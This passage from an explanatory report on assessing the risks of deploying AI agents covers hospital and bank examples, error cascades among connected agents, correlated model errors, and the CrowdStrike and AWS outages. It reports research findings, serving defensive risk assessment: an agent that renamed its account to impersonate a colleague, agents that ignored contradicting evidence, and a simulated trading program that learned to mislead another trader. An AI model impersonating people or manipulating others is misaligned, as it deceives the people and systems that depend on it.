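The classes are easy for clinicians to use, but they account very coarsely for how many patients are harmed. An error that kills two people and one that kills 200 are both classed as "catastrophic". Minor injuries to 10,000 patients who recover quickly are classed as "significant", and so is a minor injury to one patient who recovers slowly.

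Another difficulty is that the definitions of the likelihood levels don't specify a period of time. Suppose the hospital's injuries are severe but patients recover quickly, which makes each one "considerable". At 1 in 200,000 renewals, the likelihood looks "very low", which gives a tolerable rating of 2. Over a year, the chance of at least one such injury is about 97%, which fits "very high" and gives an unacceptable rating of 4. The hospital should choose the period before it rates anything, and a year is more informative than a single renewal because it accounts for the agent's workload.

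Incident reports use a different scale. NHS England's *NRLS Degree of harm FAQs* (2019) grades incidents by their actual effect on the patient, from no harm to death. If a patient with a new allergy notices the penicillin and throws it away, the incident counts as "no harm", although the hazard log should treat it as a possible death. NHS England lets organisations record actual and potential harm in separate fields. A hospital that estimated severity from actual harm alone could rate a potentially fatal error as harmless because it had not yet hurt anyone.

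The current versions of both standards date from 2018. The NHS standards directory still listed DCB0160, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), as active in July 2026. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the current versions don't adequately address AI. Focus groups wanted to keep mandatory standards, with stricter requirements for riskier products.

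NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but for now health bodies have only a duty to "have regard to" them. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. An English hospital planning to use an agent should therefore check for a new version before it completes its safety case.

### How long a service can stop

Financial regulators often express severity as time. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, requires firms to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each (*Operational resilience*, 2021). An impact tolerance is the most disruption the firm could tolerate, and must include a length of time. The firm assumes that something will go wrong and checks whether it could restore the service within that time.

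The limit applies to the whole service, so the failure of even a minor component can breach it. Suppose a bank sets a four-hour limit on disruption to outgoing payments, and an agent that checks addresses fails. Staff need three hours to switch to manual checks and two more to clear the urgent payments. The bank exceeds its limit by an hour, even though the payment system kept working.

A time limit also suits power and water, where harm can rise abruptly. If a town's tanks hold 12 hours of water, residents may not notice a failure at the treatment plant until the tanks run out and the taps go dry. Multiplying an average hourly cost by the length of the failure would miss that jump. The operator should identify which reserves would run out and how long each would last.

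Impact tolerances are less useful when an agent keeps working but does the wrong thing. Payments may leave on time and go to the wrong accounts. In that case the operator needs to know how fast losses build up and how long they will continue:

exposure = loss rate × (time to detect + time to stop)

At the hospital, a faulty update might disable the interaction check. The agent handles 250 renewals an hour. Suppose 2% of them need a warning, and the pharmacist relies on the same check and so misses all five unsafe renewals each hour. If the agent runs for eight hours before anyone stops it, 40 patients receive an unsafe drug and, at a 5% injury rate, two of them are injured. An alarm that paused the agent when the check had issued no warnings for half an hour would cut the expected number of injuries to about 0.13, or roughly a one-in-eight chance of an injury.

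### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a trading software fault that lasted about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The software was conventional, not AI, but the case is useful because the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a detailed account of how the loss grew.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old setting that switched this function on, and a change in 2005 had left the function unable to detect when an order was complete. When 212 customer orders reached the server, it kept sending more orders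 to fill them, and Knight made 4 million trades.

The average loss rate was:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

At that rate, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. This figure is rough because Knight's losses depended on the prices at which it later sold the shares, and because the rate changed during the incident. Staff trying to fix the fault removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. A response plan therefore has to include a safe way to stop the system while staff look for the cause.

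The Knight account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The account built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect in less than a second.

Knight could also have discovered the fault before it cost anything. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and the market didn't open until 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw the positions growing on a screen that displayed no limits and raised no alarm. An operator estimating its detection time should therefore measure how long staff take to act on a warning.

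The SEC (2013) also criticised Knight for reviewing its risks mostly by listing its existing controls and checking that they worked, rather than asking what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. The exposure formula turns that question into a calculation. The faulty orders also moved share prices for other investors, so Knight's own loss understates the total harm.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an error that looks modest in one case can do severe harm across a population. It was automated but not agentic, since its software applied a fixed calculation. From 2015 to November 2019, the government compared people's benefit records with their annual income from the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't provide payslips or other proof, the system could divide the annual income by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every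 fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and correctly claimed benefits for the other six, when they earned nothing. Averaging over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 without work. The system would therefore treat some income as undeclared and demand money back.

In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of just under A$2,000 each. That was about seven weeks of the basic unemployment payment for a single person. An official looking at one file might have called the error moderate because the file would not show that the scheme had repeated it hundreds of thousands of times.

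Money was only part of the harm. A royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. A 2020 settlement included A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. This A$587 million came on top of the refunds, so an assessor who counted only the money wrongly collected would have badly underestimated even the financial cost.

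The scheme at first looked like a success in the government's accounts, which recorded the debts as money owed to it. An agency that measures severity by its own losses can therefore miss a failure that harms only the public.

Robodebt also shows why the exposure formula needs a separate term for the time it takes to stop. The royal commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. Officials could have known about the fault from the start, but the government took more than four years to stop the practice. During that time, the scheme reached about 100,000 people a year on average.

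### Reversibility, vulnerability and the manual fallback

The harm from a wrong decision depends on how quickly someone can reverse it. Suppose an agent wrongly stops 100 people's benefits. If officials restore the payments after a week, the total loss is 100 person-weeks of income. If each person has to appeal and wait ten weeks, the loss is 1,000 person-weeks, so the slow appeals process makes the same error ten times as severe. Back payments return the money, but they may come too late to prevent an eviction.

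The harm also depends on who is affected. If 20 of the 100 people have no savings, the ten-week delay includes 200 person-weeks in which someone may be unable to buy food or pay rent. An average loss per person would not show this, so the agency should count vulnerable people separately. It should also check whether the agent makes more mistakes with them, for example because their work is irregular or their records are incomplete.

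A manual fallback can limit the harm by letting the operator switch the agent off without stopping the service, but only if enough people are available to do the work. At five minutes each, the hospital's 2,000 daily renewals would take 167 hours of work, which requires about 21 staff on eight-hour shifts. If the hospital can find only 12, they will complete 1,152 renewals a day and leave 848 waiting.

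The fallback gets weaker as staff lose practice. If the same 12 people now need eight minutes for each renewal, they will complete only 720 a day, and the backlog after three days will grow from about 2,500 to more than 3,800. They may also make more mistakes. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors found growths in the bowel in 28% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI to help find them, and in 22% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

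A hospital that assumes its staff can take over at their old speed will therefore underestimate the harm from an outage. It can estimate the harm better by switching the agent off for a few hours at a quiet time each month and counting how many renewals staff complete and how many they get wrong. The drills would also give staff some of the practice they have lost.

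## How one error spreads through connected agents and software

The estimates so far treat the hospital's agent as if it worked alone. When several agents share records and hand work to one another, one mistake can cause others, and the later mistakes can hide the first. Engineers call this chain a cascade, and an operator that assesses each agent separately will miss it.

### How a false value comes to look true

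Suppose the hospital adds three agents. One files letters from other clinics, one schedules blood tests and one summarizes patients' histories. A letter gives a patient's kidney function as 30, on a scale where 90 or more is normal, and the filing agent records it as 80.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The filing agent writes 80 in the patient's record |
| 2 | The renewal agent reads the 80 and renews a drug that is unsafe for someone with weak kidneys |
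| 3 | The scheduling agent moves the next blood test from three months away to twelve |
| 30 | The summary agent writes that the patient is stable on the current dose |
| 90 | The renewal agent reads all of this and renews the drug again |

By day 90, several entries support the renewal, and they all come from one misread number. A pharmacist who compares them will find no conflict. The error has also postponed the blood test that would have exposed it. Even if someone corrects the 80, the summary and the test date will still be wrong.

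The hospital could require a source for every entry, such as a lab result, a letter or an earlier entry. The pharmacist could then see that the only evidence for the renewal is one letter, and staff who corrected the number could find everything that depended on it.

### Four routes for an error

In the kidney case, the error spread through shared data. Errors can also spread through delegation, when one agent gives another the wrong task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the team never saw the real question. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else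 and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Retries are a third way an error can spread. Ordinary software can label each request so that the receiver recognises a repeat and discards it. But an agent rewrites its request each time, so a label computed from the text may change. If the pharmacy queue accepts a renewal but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may submit the renewal again and the patient may receive two supplies. The hospital can prevent this by building the label from the patient number, prescription number and renewal period.

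A retry can also repeat the original mistake. The agents in Wang and colleagues' sample responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt, but never fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from the plan, the task or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

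Finally, agents can overload the software they depend on. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, divide an AI system into eleven layers, from hardware up to agents, and note that poor reasoning at the top can strain the infrastructure below. Suppose the hospital's 250 renewals an hour require 1,000 database lookups. If the database stops responding, and the agent, its tool and the network software each make up to three attempts, one lookup can become 27 (3 × 3 × 3). The database could then face 27,000 requests an hour when it is least able to handle them. Allowing only one of the three to retry would limit the load to 3,000 requests an hour.

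Faults can also spread upwards, from the software to the agents. Xing and Lin think this direction is more likely because agents depend on everything below them. Wang and colleagues found an example in a public collection of failed runs. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labellers had blamed one of the other agents for 21 of those 25 failures.

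### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure how far an error spreads by planting one and following it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in each of six common multi-agent frameworks an outdated notice about a data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up repeating or relying on the notice, even in some groups with a reviewer.

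The arrangement of the agents affected how fast and how far the error spread. In a chain, it moved from one agent to the next, while in groups where agents broadcast to each other, it reached nearly every agent within three steps. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, the infection rate was 100% when the error started with the coordinator, but 10% and 16% when it started with a worker.

The researchers' model of this process gives a simple rule for when a small error will grow. Suppose each agent reads the messages of k others, adopts an error from any one of them with probability β per round, and drops an adopted error with probability δ per round. The error grows at first if:

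β × k > δ

If each agent reads four others and β is 10%, agents would have to drop the error at least 40% of the time each round to contain it. When the researchers fitted the model to four arrangements, this rate, δ, was never above 2.5%.

The experiment made it easy for the error to spread because the notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents tend to trust. A bare false claim in an ordinary message reached the final result in under 12% of runs in most of the frameworks. The 100% figure therefore indicates how far a trusted error can spread, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary mistakes spread. Xie and colleagues also built a filter that splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims already confirmed. It kept planted errors out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

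An error does much more damage when all the agents receive it directly than when only one does. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three models in six arrangements on questions that require facts from several documents. When they put a factual error in the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but still lost 21 to 33 points when all its agents received one.

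Agents often have the evidence to stop an error but don't use it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run ended, and in 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch an error and go on to succeed. Another limitation is that an AI model labelled the runs. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of them, and the model placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake 59% of the time. People have not yet checked the model's other labels, such as whether an agent ignored evidence.

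*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents coped better with faulty members than groups of traditional software agents did. This suggests that language models can reject some bad messages, but a hospital would still need to know how many they accept.

### When two checks miss the same error

A second check can catch errors that the first misses. If each check misses 1% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.01% (1% × 1%). But the checks may share a model, a supplier or a data source, and then one flaw can defeat both, as the outdated allergy list did in the penicillin case. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

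The beta-factor model is a simple way to include shared causes. It splits each check's miss rate, q, into a share β that affects both checks at once and a remainder that is independent. (This β has nothing to do with the one in Xie and colleagues' model.)

chance that both miss = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1% and β at 0.1, this gives 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the figure for independent checks. If the hospital's agent makes one serious error a day, an error would get past both checks about every two and a half years on average, compared with every 27 years if the checks were independent.

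The formula also helps the hospital compare improvements.

| Arrangement | Errors that every check misses |
|---|---|
| Two checks, each missing 1%, with a tenth of misses shared | 0.108% |
| The same, plus a third check with the same shared cause | 0.100% |
| Two checks, each missing 0.5%, with a tenth of misses shared | 0.052% |
| Two checks, each missing 1%, with a hundredth of misses shared | 0.020% |

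The third check adds almost nothing because it fails for the same reason as the other two. In this example, making the checks less alike helps most.

The hospital has to estimate β for its own checks. It could plant 10,000 known errors in a test copy of its system. The first check should miss about 100 of them. If the checks are independent, the second will miss about one of those 100. If a tenth of the misses share a cause, it will miss about 11. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, including errors in the data that both checks read.

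### How similar different models' mistakes are

Several studies have found that different models make many of the same mistakes, so using models from different companies does not guarantee independent checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

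*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. Models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the same problem in forecasts and puts the average correlation between three models' errors at 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

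Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of models is worth. If k models' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine models from seven families, φ was 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 2.6 (1/0.39). All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. People also disagree on some of the questions, so a medical panel might do better.

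Correlations between pairs of models can still understate the risk that every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same maths problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. That was about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations, although the estimate is based on only 17 problems.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) offers the most useful comparison for a hospital choosing a second model as a checker. The study tested 15 models on true and false claims, mainly by reading the models' internal activity. By one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly. The models' accuracy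 mattered more than their family. If a correlation of 0.26 also held for two checks that each miss 1% of errors, both would miss about 0.27% of errors, which is 27 times the rate expected if their misses were independent.

### Mapping and testing the connections

An assessor can begin with a dependency map, which shows what each agent reads and writes and which software it needs. The map should include data feeds and suppliers, since two checks that look separate may use the same drug database. Xing and Lin list mapping dependencies across layers as an open research problem, so the hospital will probably have to build its map by hand from permissions and logs.

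The map lets the assessor count what each agent can reach, including through other agents. The hospital's filing agent can write only to the patient record, but three other agents read that record and write to the pharmacy queue, the test calendar and the patient summaries. An error by the filing agent can therefore reach four places in two steps. If no other agent reads the calendar, the scheduling agent's errors can reach only the calendar. A hospital that tiered its agents by direct permissions alone would probably assess the filing agent too lightly.

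A map shows where an error could spread. To test whether it would, engineers use fault injection, deliberately introducing a fault and watching what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. The hospital could make a test copy of its system with invented patients, change one kidney result from 30 to 80, and record how many entries come to depend on it and how long it takes for anyone to notice. Staff should then correct the result and see which false entries remain. Because agents vary from run to run, staff should repeat the test many times, with and without the fault.

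Tools for this are still incomplete. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes one that can introduce faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. It doesn't yet cover faults in memory, so the hospital would have to write its own test for the kidney case.

Yu and colleagues predicted how errors spread between agents by measuring how each agent responds to errors in its input and combining the results along the connections. This avoids testing every combination of fault and agent, which would take too long in a large system. When conditions were ranked by how strongly errors spread, the predicted ranking had a correlation of about 0.84 with the measured one. Predictions of the amount of spread were less dependable. The method could help a hospital choose which connections to test first, but not estimate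 how many patients an error would affect.

### The mathematics of conditional risk

Once one agent has failed, the assessor needs to know how much more likely the others are to fail. Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) answer this for a much simpler kind of agent in *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*. The agents try to agree on a number, such as a meeting time. Each keeps moving its estimate towards the others', but it receives those estimates after a delay, and random noise disturbs every estimate. An agent fails if its estimate ends up too far from the group's average.

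The noise makes the agents' deviations follow a bell curve, and the correlation between two agents' deviations depends on the network, the delay and the noise. Suppose each agent's deviation has a standard deviation of one minute, two agents' deviations have a correlation of 0.6, and being more than two minutes early or late counts as failure. Normally, each agent has about a 5% chance of failing. If the first is three minutes late, the second is expected to be 1.8 minutes late (0.6 × 3), and its chance of failing rises to about 40%.

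Liu and colleagues measure the average deviation in the worst cases, given what is known about the agents that have failed. They also give a quick way to update the risk after each new failure, and show that for a given delay, no network design can reduce the risk below a certain level.

These formulas describe agents that average noisy numbers and face small random disturbances, so they don't apply to the hospital's language models or to an error like a misread letter. But the hospital can estimate the same kind of conditional risk from its fault-injection tests, by comparing how often the renewal agent makes a serious error when the filing agent has made a mistake and when it hasn't.

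### When another agent or check helps

Adding agents can improve results or make them much worse, depending on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. On financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question separately, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team lowered the success rate, from 57% to as low as 17%. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time.

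Agent teams whose members or coordinator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while teams without such checks made 4.6% more. The study also reports that unchecked teams amplified errors 17.2-fold. That figure comes from an analysis of the work recorded during each run, not from the rate of failed tasks, which rose only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with, so a hospital willing to pay for more computing might see better results.

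For the hospital, this favours giving each agent a question it can answer on its own, such as whether a drug interacts with another or whether the patient's kidneys can clear it. Splitting one renewal among an agent that reads the record, one that decides and one that writes the result would mainly add handoffs where information could get lost.

A new check is most useful if it uses different evidence. A second model, even one from another company, will probably approve the renewal if it reads the recorded 80, but a simple program that compares the record with the original letter could catch the mistake.

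Each check also adds work. If a second model wrongly flags 2% of the hospital's 2,000 daily renewals, the pharmacist will have 40 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each will take more than three hours of an eight-hour shift and leave less than nine seconds for each of the other renewals.

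## How a failure spreads across institutions and sectors

An operator's plan for its own failures may not work when other organisations fail on the same day. Suppose four of the 12 people who would renew prescriptions by hand at the illustrative hospital come from an agency that also serves neighbouring hospitals. If the model's supplier has an outage, those hospitals may need the same agency staff. The illustrative hospital would then have eight people, who complete 768 renewals a day instead of 1,152.

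### Four kinds of dependence

Engineers who study infrastructure usually distinguish four ways in which one service can depend on another.

- Physical: a service needs something that another produces, as a hospital needs electricity and water.
- Digital: a service needs another's data or software. The hospital's agent can't work if it can't reach the model.
- Geographic: the services are close enough for one event to damage both, such as a flood that reaches the hospital's server room and the telephone exchange next door.
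- Organisational: contracts, money, staff or rules connect the services, as with two hospitals that use the same staffing agency.

Dependencies can form loops. A power company controls its grid over telecom networks, and those networks need electricity, so a failure in either can spread to the other and back.

An operator sees only a small part of this network. The hospital knows which companies it pays, but perhaps not which data centre its model supplier rents, or who else would need the same backup in an emergency. AI can also add connections between systems that have no physical link. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, that a failure can spread between such systems through shared models, software and data.

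### Calculating the combined loss

The input-output inoperability model estimates how much function each service loses once these effects have spread. Yacov Haimes and colleagues developed it in the early 2000s from Wassily Leontief's model of how industries buy from one another. Its equation is:

x = Ax + c

Here x lists the share of normal function that each service loses in the end, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and c lists the share that each service loses directly from the original event. In the dependency table A, the entry in row i and column j is the share of its function that service i would lose if service j failed completely. Multiplying A by x gives the losses that services pass on to one another.

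Suppose a cloud service directly loses 30% of its function. Payments depend on the cloud at 0.6, and the cloud depends on payments at 0.1, perhaps because it has to pay its own suppliers. Payments lose nothing directly. The equations are:

cloud loss = 0.1 × payments loss + 0.3

payments loss = 0.6 × cloud loss

Payments first lose 18% (0.6 × 30%). That costs the cloud another 1.8 percentage points, which costs payments another 1.1, and so on in ever smaller steps. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the end point:

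cloud loss = 0.3 / (1 − 0.06) ≈ 32%

payments loss = 0.6 × 0.32 ≈ 19%

With many services, a computer solves all the equations at once, as x = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix.

The hospital's pharmacy depends on the cloud at 0.5 and on payments at 0.2. If the hospital considered only its own cloud contract and the original 30% failure, it would expect the pharmacy to lose 15% of its function. The full calculation gives about 20%. The other five points come from the payment system and from the loop between payments and the cloud, neither of which appears in the hospital's contract.

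The model omits backups, so it can't represent a generator that protects a hospital completely for a day and then runs out of fuel. It gives the final losses but not when they occur or how long they last. It also assumes that people behave as usual, although customers who hear that payments are failing may rush to withdraw cash. And it treats every effect as proportional, so losing 10% of the cloud always does a tenth of the damage of losing all of it.

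The entries in A are also hard to estimate. Economists often derive them from how much industries spend on one another's products. This works better for steel than for software, because a bank may spend a tiny part of its budget on a security program that can stop all its computers.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

Software from CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused one of the largest computer failures on record. The software watches for cyberattacks from deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong.

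In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a way to detect a new kind of attack. Its definition called for 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because the tests and early updates accepted any value for the 21st input. On 19 July, an update required a specific value. The software tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's program for checking updates was also written for 21 inputs, so it had approved the faulty update.

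On 19 July, more than 8 million Windows systems began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. By 29 July, CrowdStrike's software was running again on about 99% of the usual number of machines.

The best measurements of the outage's effects come from American hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet scans to look for hospital services that had stopped responding, and found disruptions at 759 hospitals. That was about a third of the 2,232 with data, according to Digital Health Insights. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that 239 of the 1,098 affected services were for patients. The scans do not show whether any patients were harmed.

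During the CrowdStrike outage, some hospitals delayed or cancelled procedures or sent patients elsewhere. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reports that hospitals were also affected indirectly because local emergency call centres were down, so even a hospital with no CrowdStrike software could have been affected. Rough estimates from Digital Health Insights put the cost at $5 billion to $10 billion for Fortune 500 companies and close to $2 billion for health care.

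CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them. If a first stage had reached only 1% of the machines that crashed, and the company had stopped there, about 80,000 would have failed instead of 8 million. The hospital should ask its model supplier for similar control. But if every hospital waits a week before installing an update, they will all discover its faults on the same day, so the supplier or a regulator needs to stagger the dates.

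### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other organisations. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a fault in its Northern Virginia region spread on 19 and 20 October 2025. The fault began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use.

AWS keeps the database's internet addresses up to date with software that writes plans and three separate programs that apply them. One of these programs was running unusually late. A second applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The late program then overwrote the new plan with an old one, which the second program deleted. That left the database with no address, and the software couldn't repair the error by itself.

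| Time (US Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's address disappears |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore it, but customers still can't start new virtual servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | New servers begin to start, though many requests still fail |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that has been removing healthy equipment |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

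Engineers restored the database's address in 2 hours 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted 14 and a half hours. AWS's physical servers must check in regularly with a management system that relies on the database. During the outage, many servers could not check in and lost their registration. When the database returned, so many tried to register again that their attempts expired before the system could finish them, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

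Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but people who phoned call centres that used AWS heard busy tones or error messages. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. For about an hour and a half, users of one AWS data service around the world couldn't run queries if they used a common type of login, because a defect made the service check those logins in Virginia. AWS doesn't estimate its customers' losses.

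An operator should plan around its own recovery time, which may be much longer than the supplier's repair time. A bank that can tolerate four hours without payments might still exceed that limit even if the supplier completes its repair in under three hours.

The CrowdStrike and AWS failures are good evidence that a shared supplier can stop many organisations at once. No AI agent caused either failure, however, and an assessor can't use them to estimate how often a model supplier will fail.

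### Why a bank's own assessment can miss concentration

Suppose 100 banks each depend on a supplier with a 2% chance of a day-long outage each year. If every bank has a different supplier and the outages are independent, about two banks a year lose a day of service, almost never on the same date. If all the banks share one supplier, there are no outages in 98 years out of 100, and in each of the other two every bank stops on the same day. Both cases average two bank outages a year. Because each bank correctly reports a 2% risk either way, only someone who knows which supplier every bank uses can tell the two cases apart.

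A bank may add to the financial system's risk by reducing its own. If banks use different suppliers that each have a 2% yearly chance of an outage, and the largest supplier has a 1% chance, each bank halves its risk by switching to the largest. Once they have all switched, the yearly chance that every bank stops at the same time has risen from almost zero to 1%.

### How trading agents could sell together

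Agents can also cause trouble together when none of them has failed. Suppose 50 investment funds let agents manage their shares, and each fund that sells pushes the price down by 0.2%. Bad news cuts the price by 5%. If every agent sells after a 5% fall, all 50 sell, and the total fall reaches 15%. If the agents have different selling points, spaced 0.4 percentage points apart from 5% upwards, one sells, the price falls to 5.2% below its starting point, and no other agent reaches its limit. (These numbers are illustrative and treat each sale as the same number of percentage points.)

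*Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of research on AI traders, explains why agents might start selling at the same point. Their developers may start from the same few models and train them further on similar financial texts. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates agents that advise investors using the same market data and risk models. Their combined orders move prices, and the new prices feed into each agent's next risk check, which can prompt more selling.

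Markets had this problem before language models existed. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs with similar rules helped to temporarily erase nearly $1 trillion of market value.

### What the simulations have found

In one important respect, AI traders herd less than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a laboratory experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded an asset. Each trader received a private clue about its value and could see earlier trades. Herding meant ignoring the clue to follow the market. Four language models followed their own clue in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the set-up, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models traded on other traders' actions in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and when the models did, they went against the market trend.

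Instructions and labels could change this behaviour. When Hansen and Lee explained how to maximise profit, the models followed earlier trades in some cases when this was profitable, though they still tended to avoid it. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

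Agents can also act alike without copying one another, because they may read the same news and make the same mistake. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this possibility. They separated each agent's trading into a part that responds to the gap between price and true value, and a remainder. If N agents' remainders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

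(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Part of the variance shrinks as more agents join, but the rest doesn't. For seven models facing 64 trading scenarios, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could never fall below 0.010, however many agents took part. Adding agents could therefore remove only about half of it.

More capable models acted more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This is discouraging for regulators who hope that using several suppliers will solve the problem. But the result is based on only seven models, compared in 21 pairs, and the much larger comparison by Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors.

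Ross and colleagues put three language models into a simulated market for one asset. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and that agents should use a lower one. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. One model traded in the right direction 42% of the time.

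This was a harsh test, since every agent received the same false advice and no firm filtered it. But someone might profit from spreading such advice. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research, describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled posts on a social feed. The program learned to mislead another trader and raised its own profit by about 50%.

Using a variety of models doesn't guarantee stability. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) placed six AI agents at a time in a market where the price depends on their average forecast, so optimistic forecasts push it up. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, which makes its fundamental value 60 (3/0.05). A market counted as having a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Human players had produced bubbles in five of six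 markets. When all six agents used the same model, four of the 15 models tested always produced bubbles, one did so 40% of the time, and ten never did.

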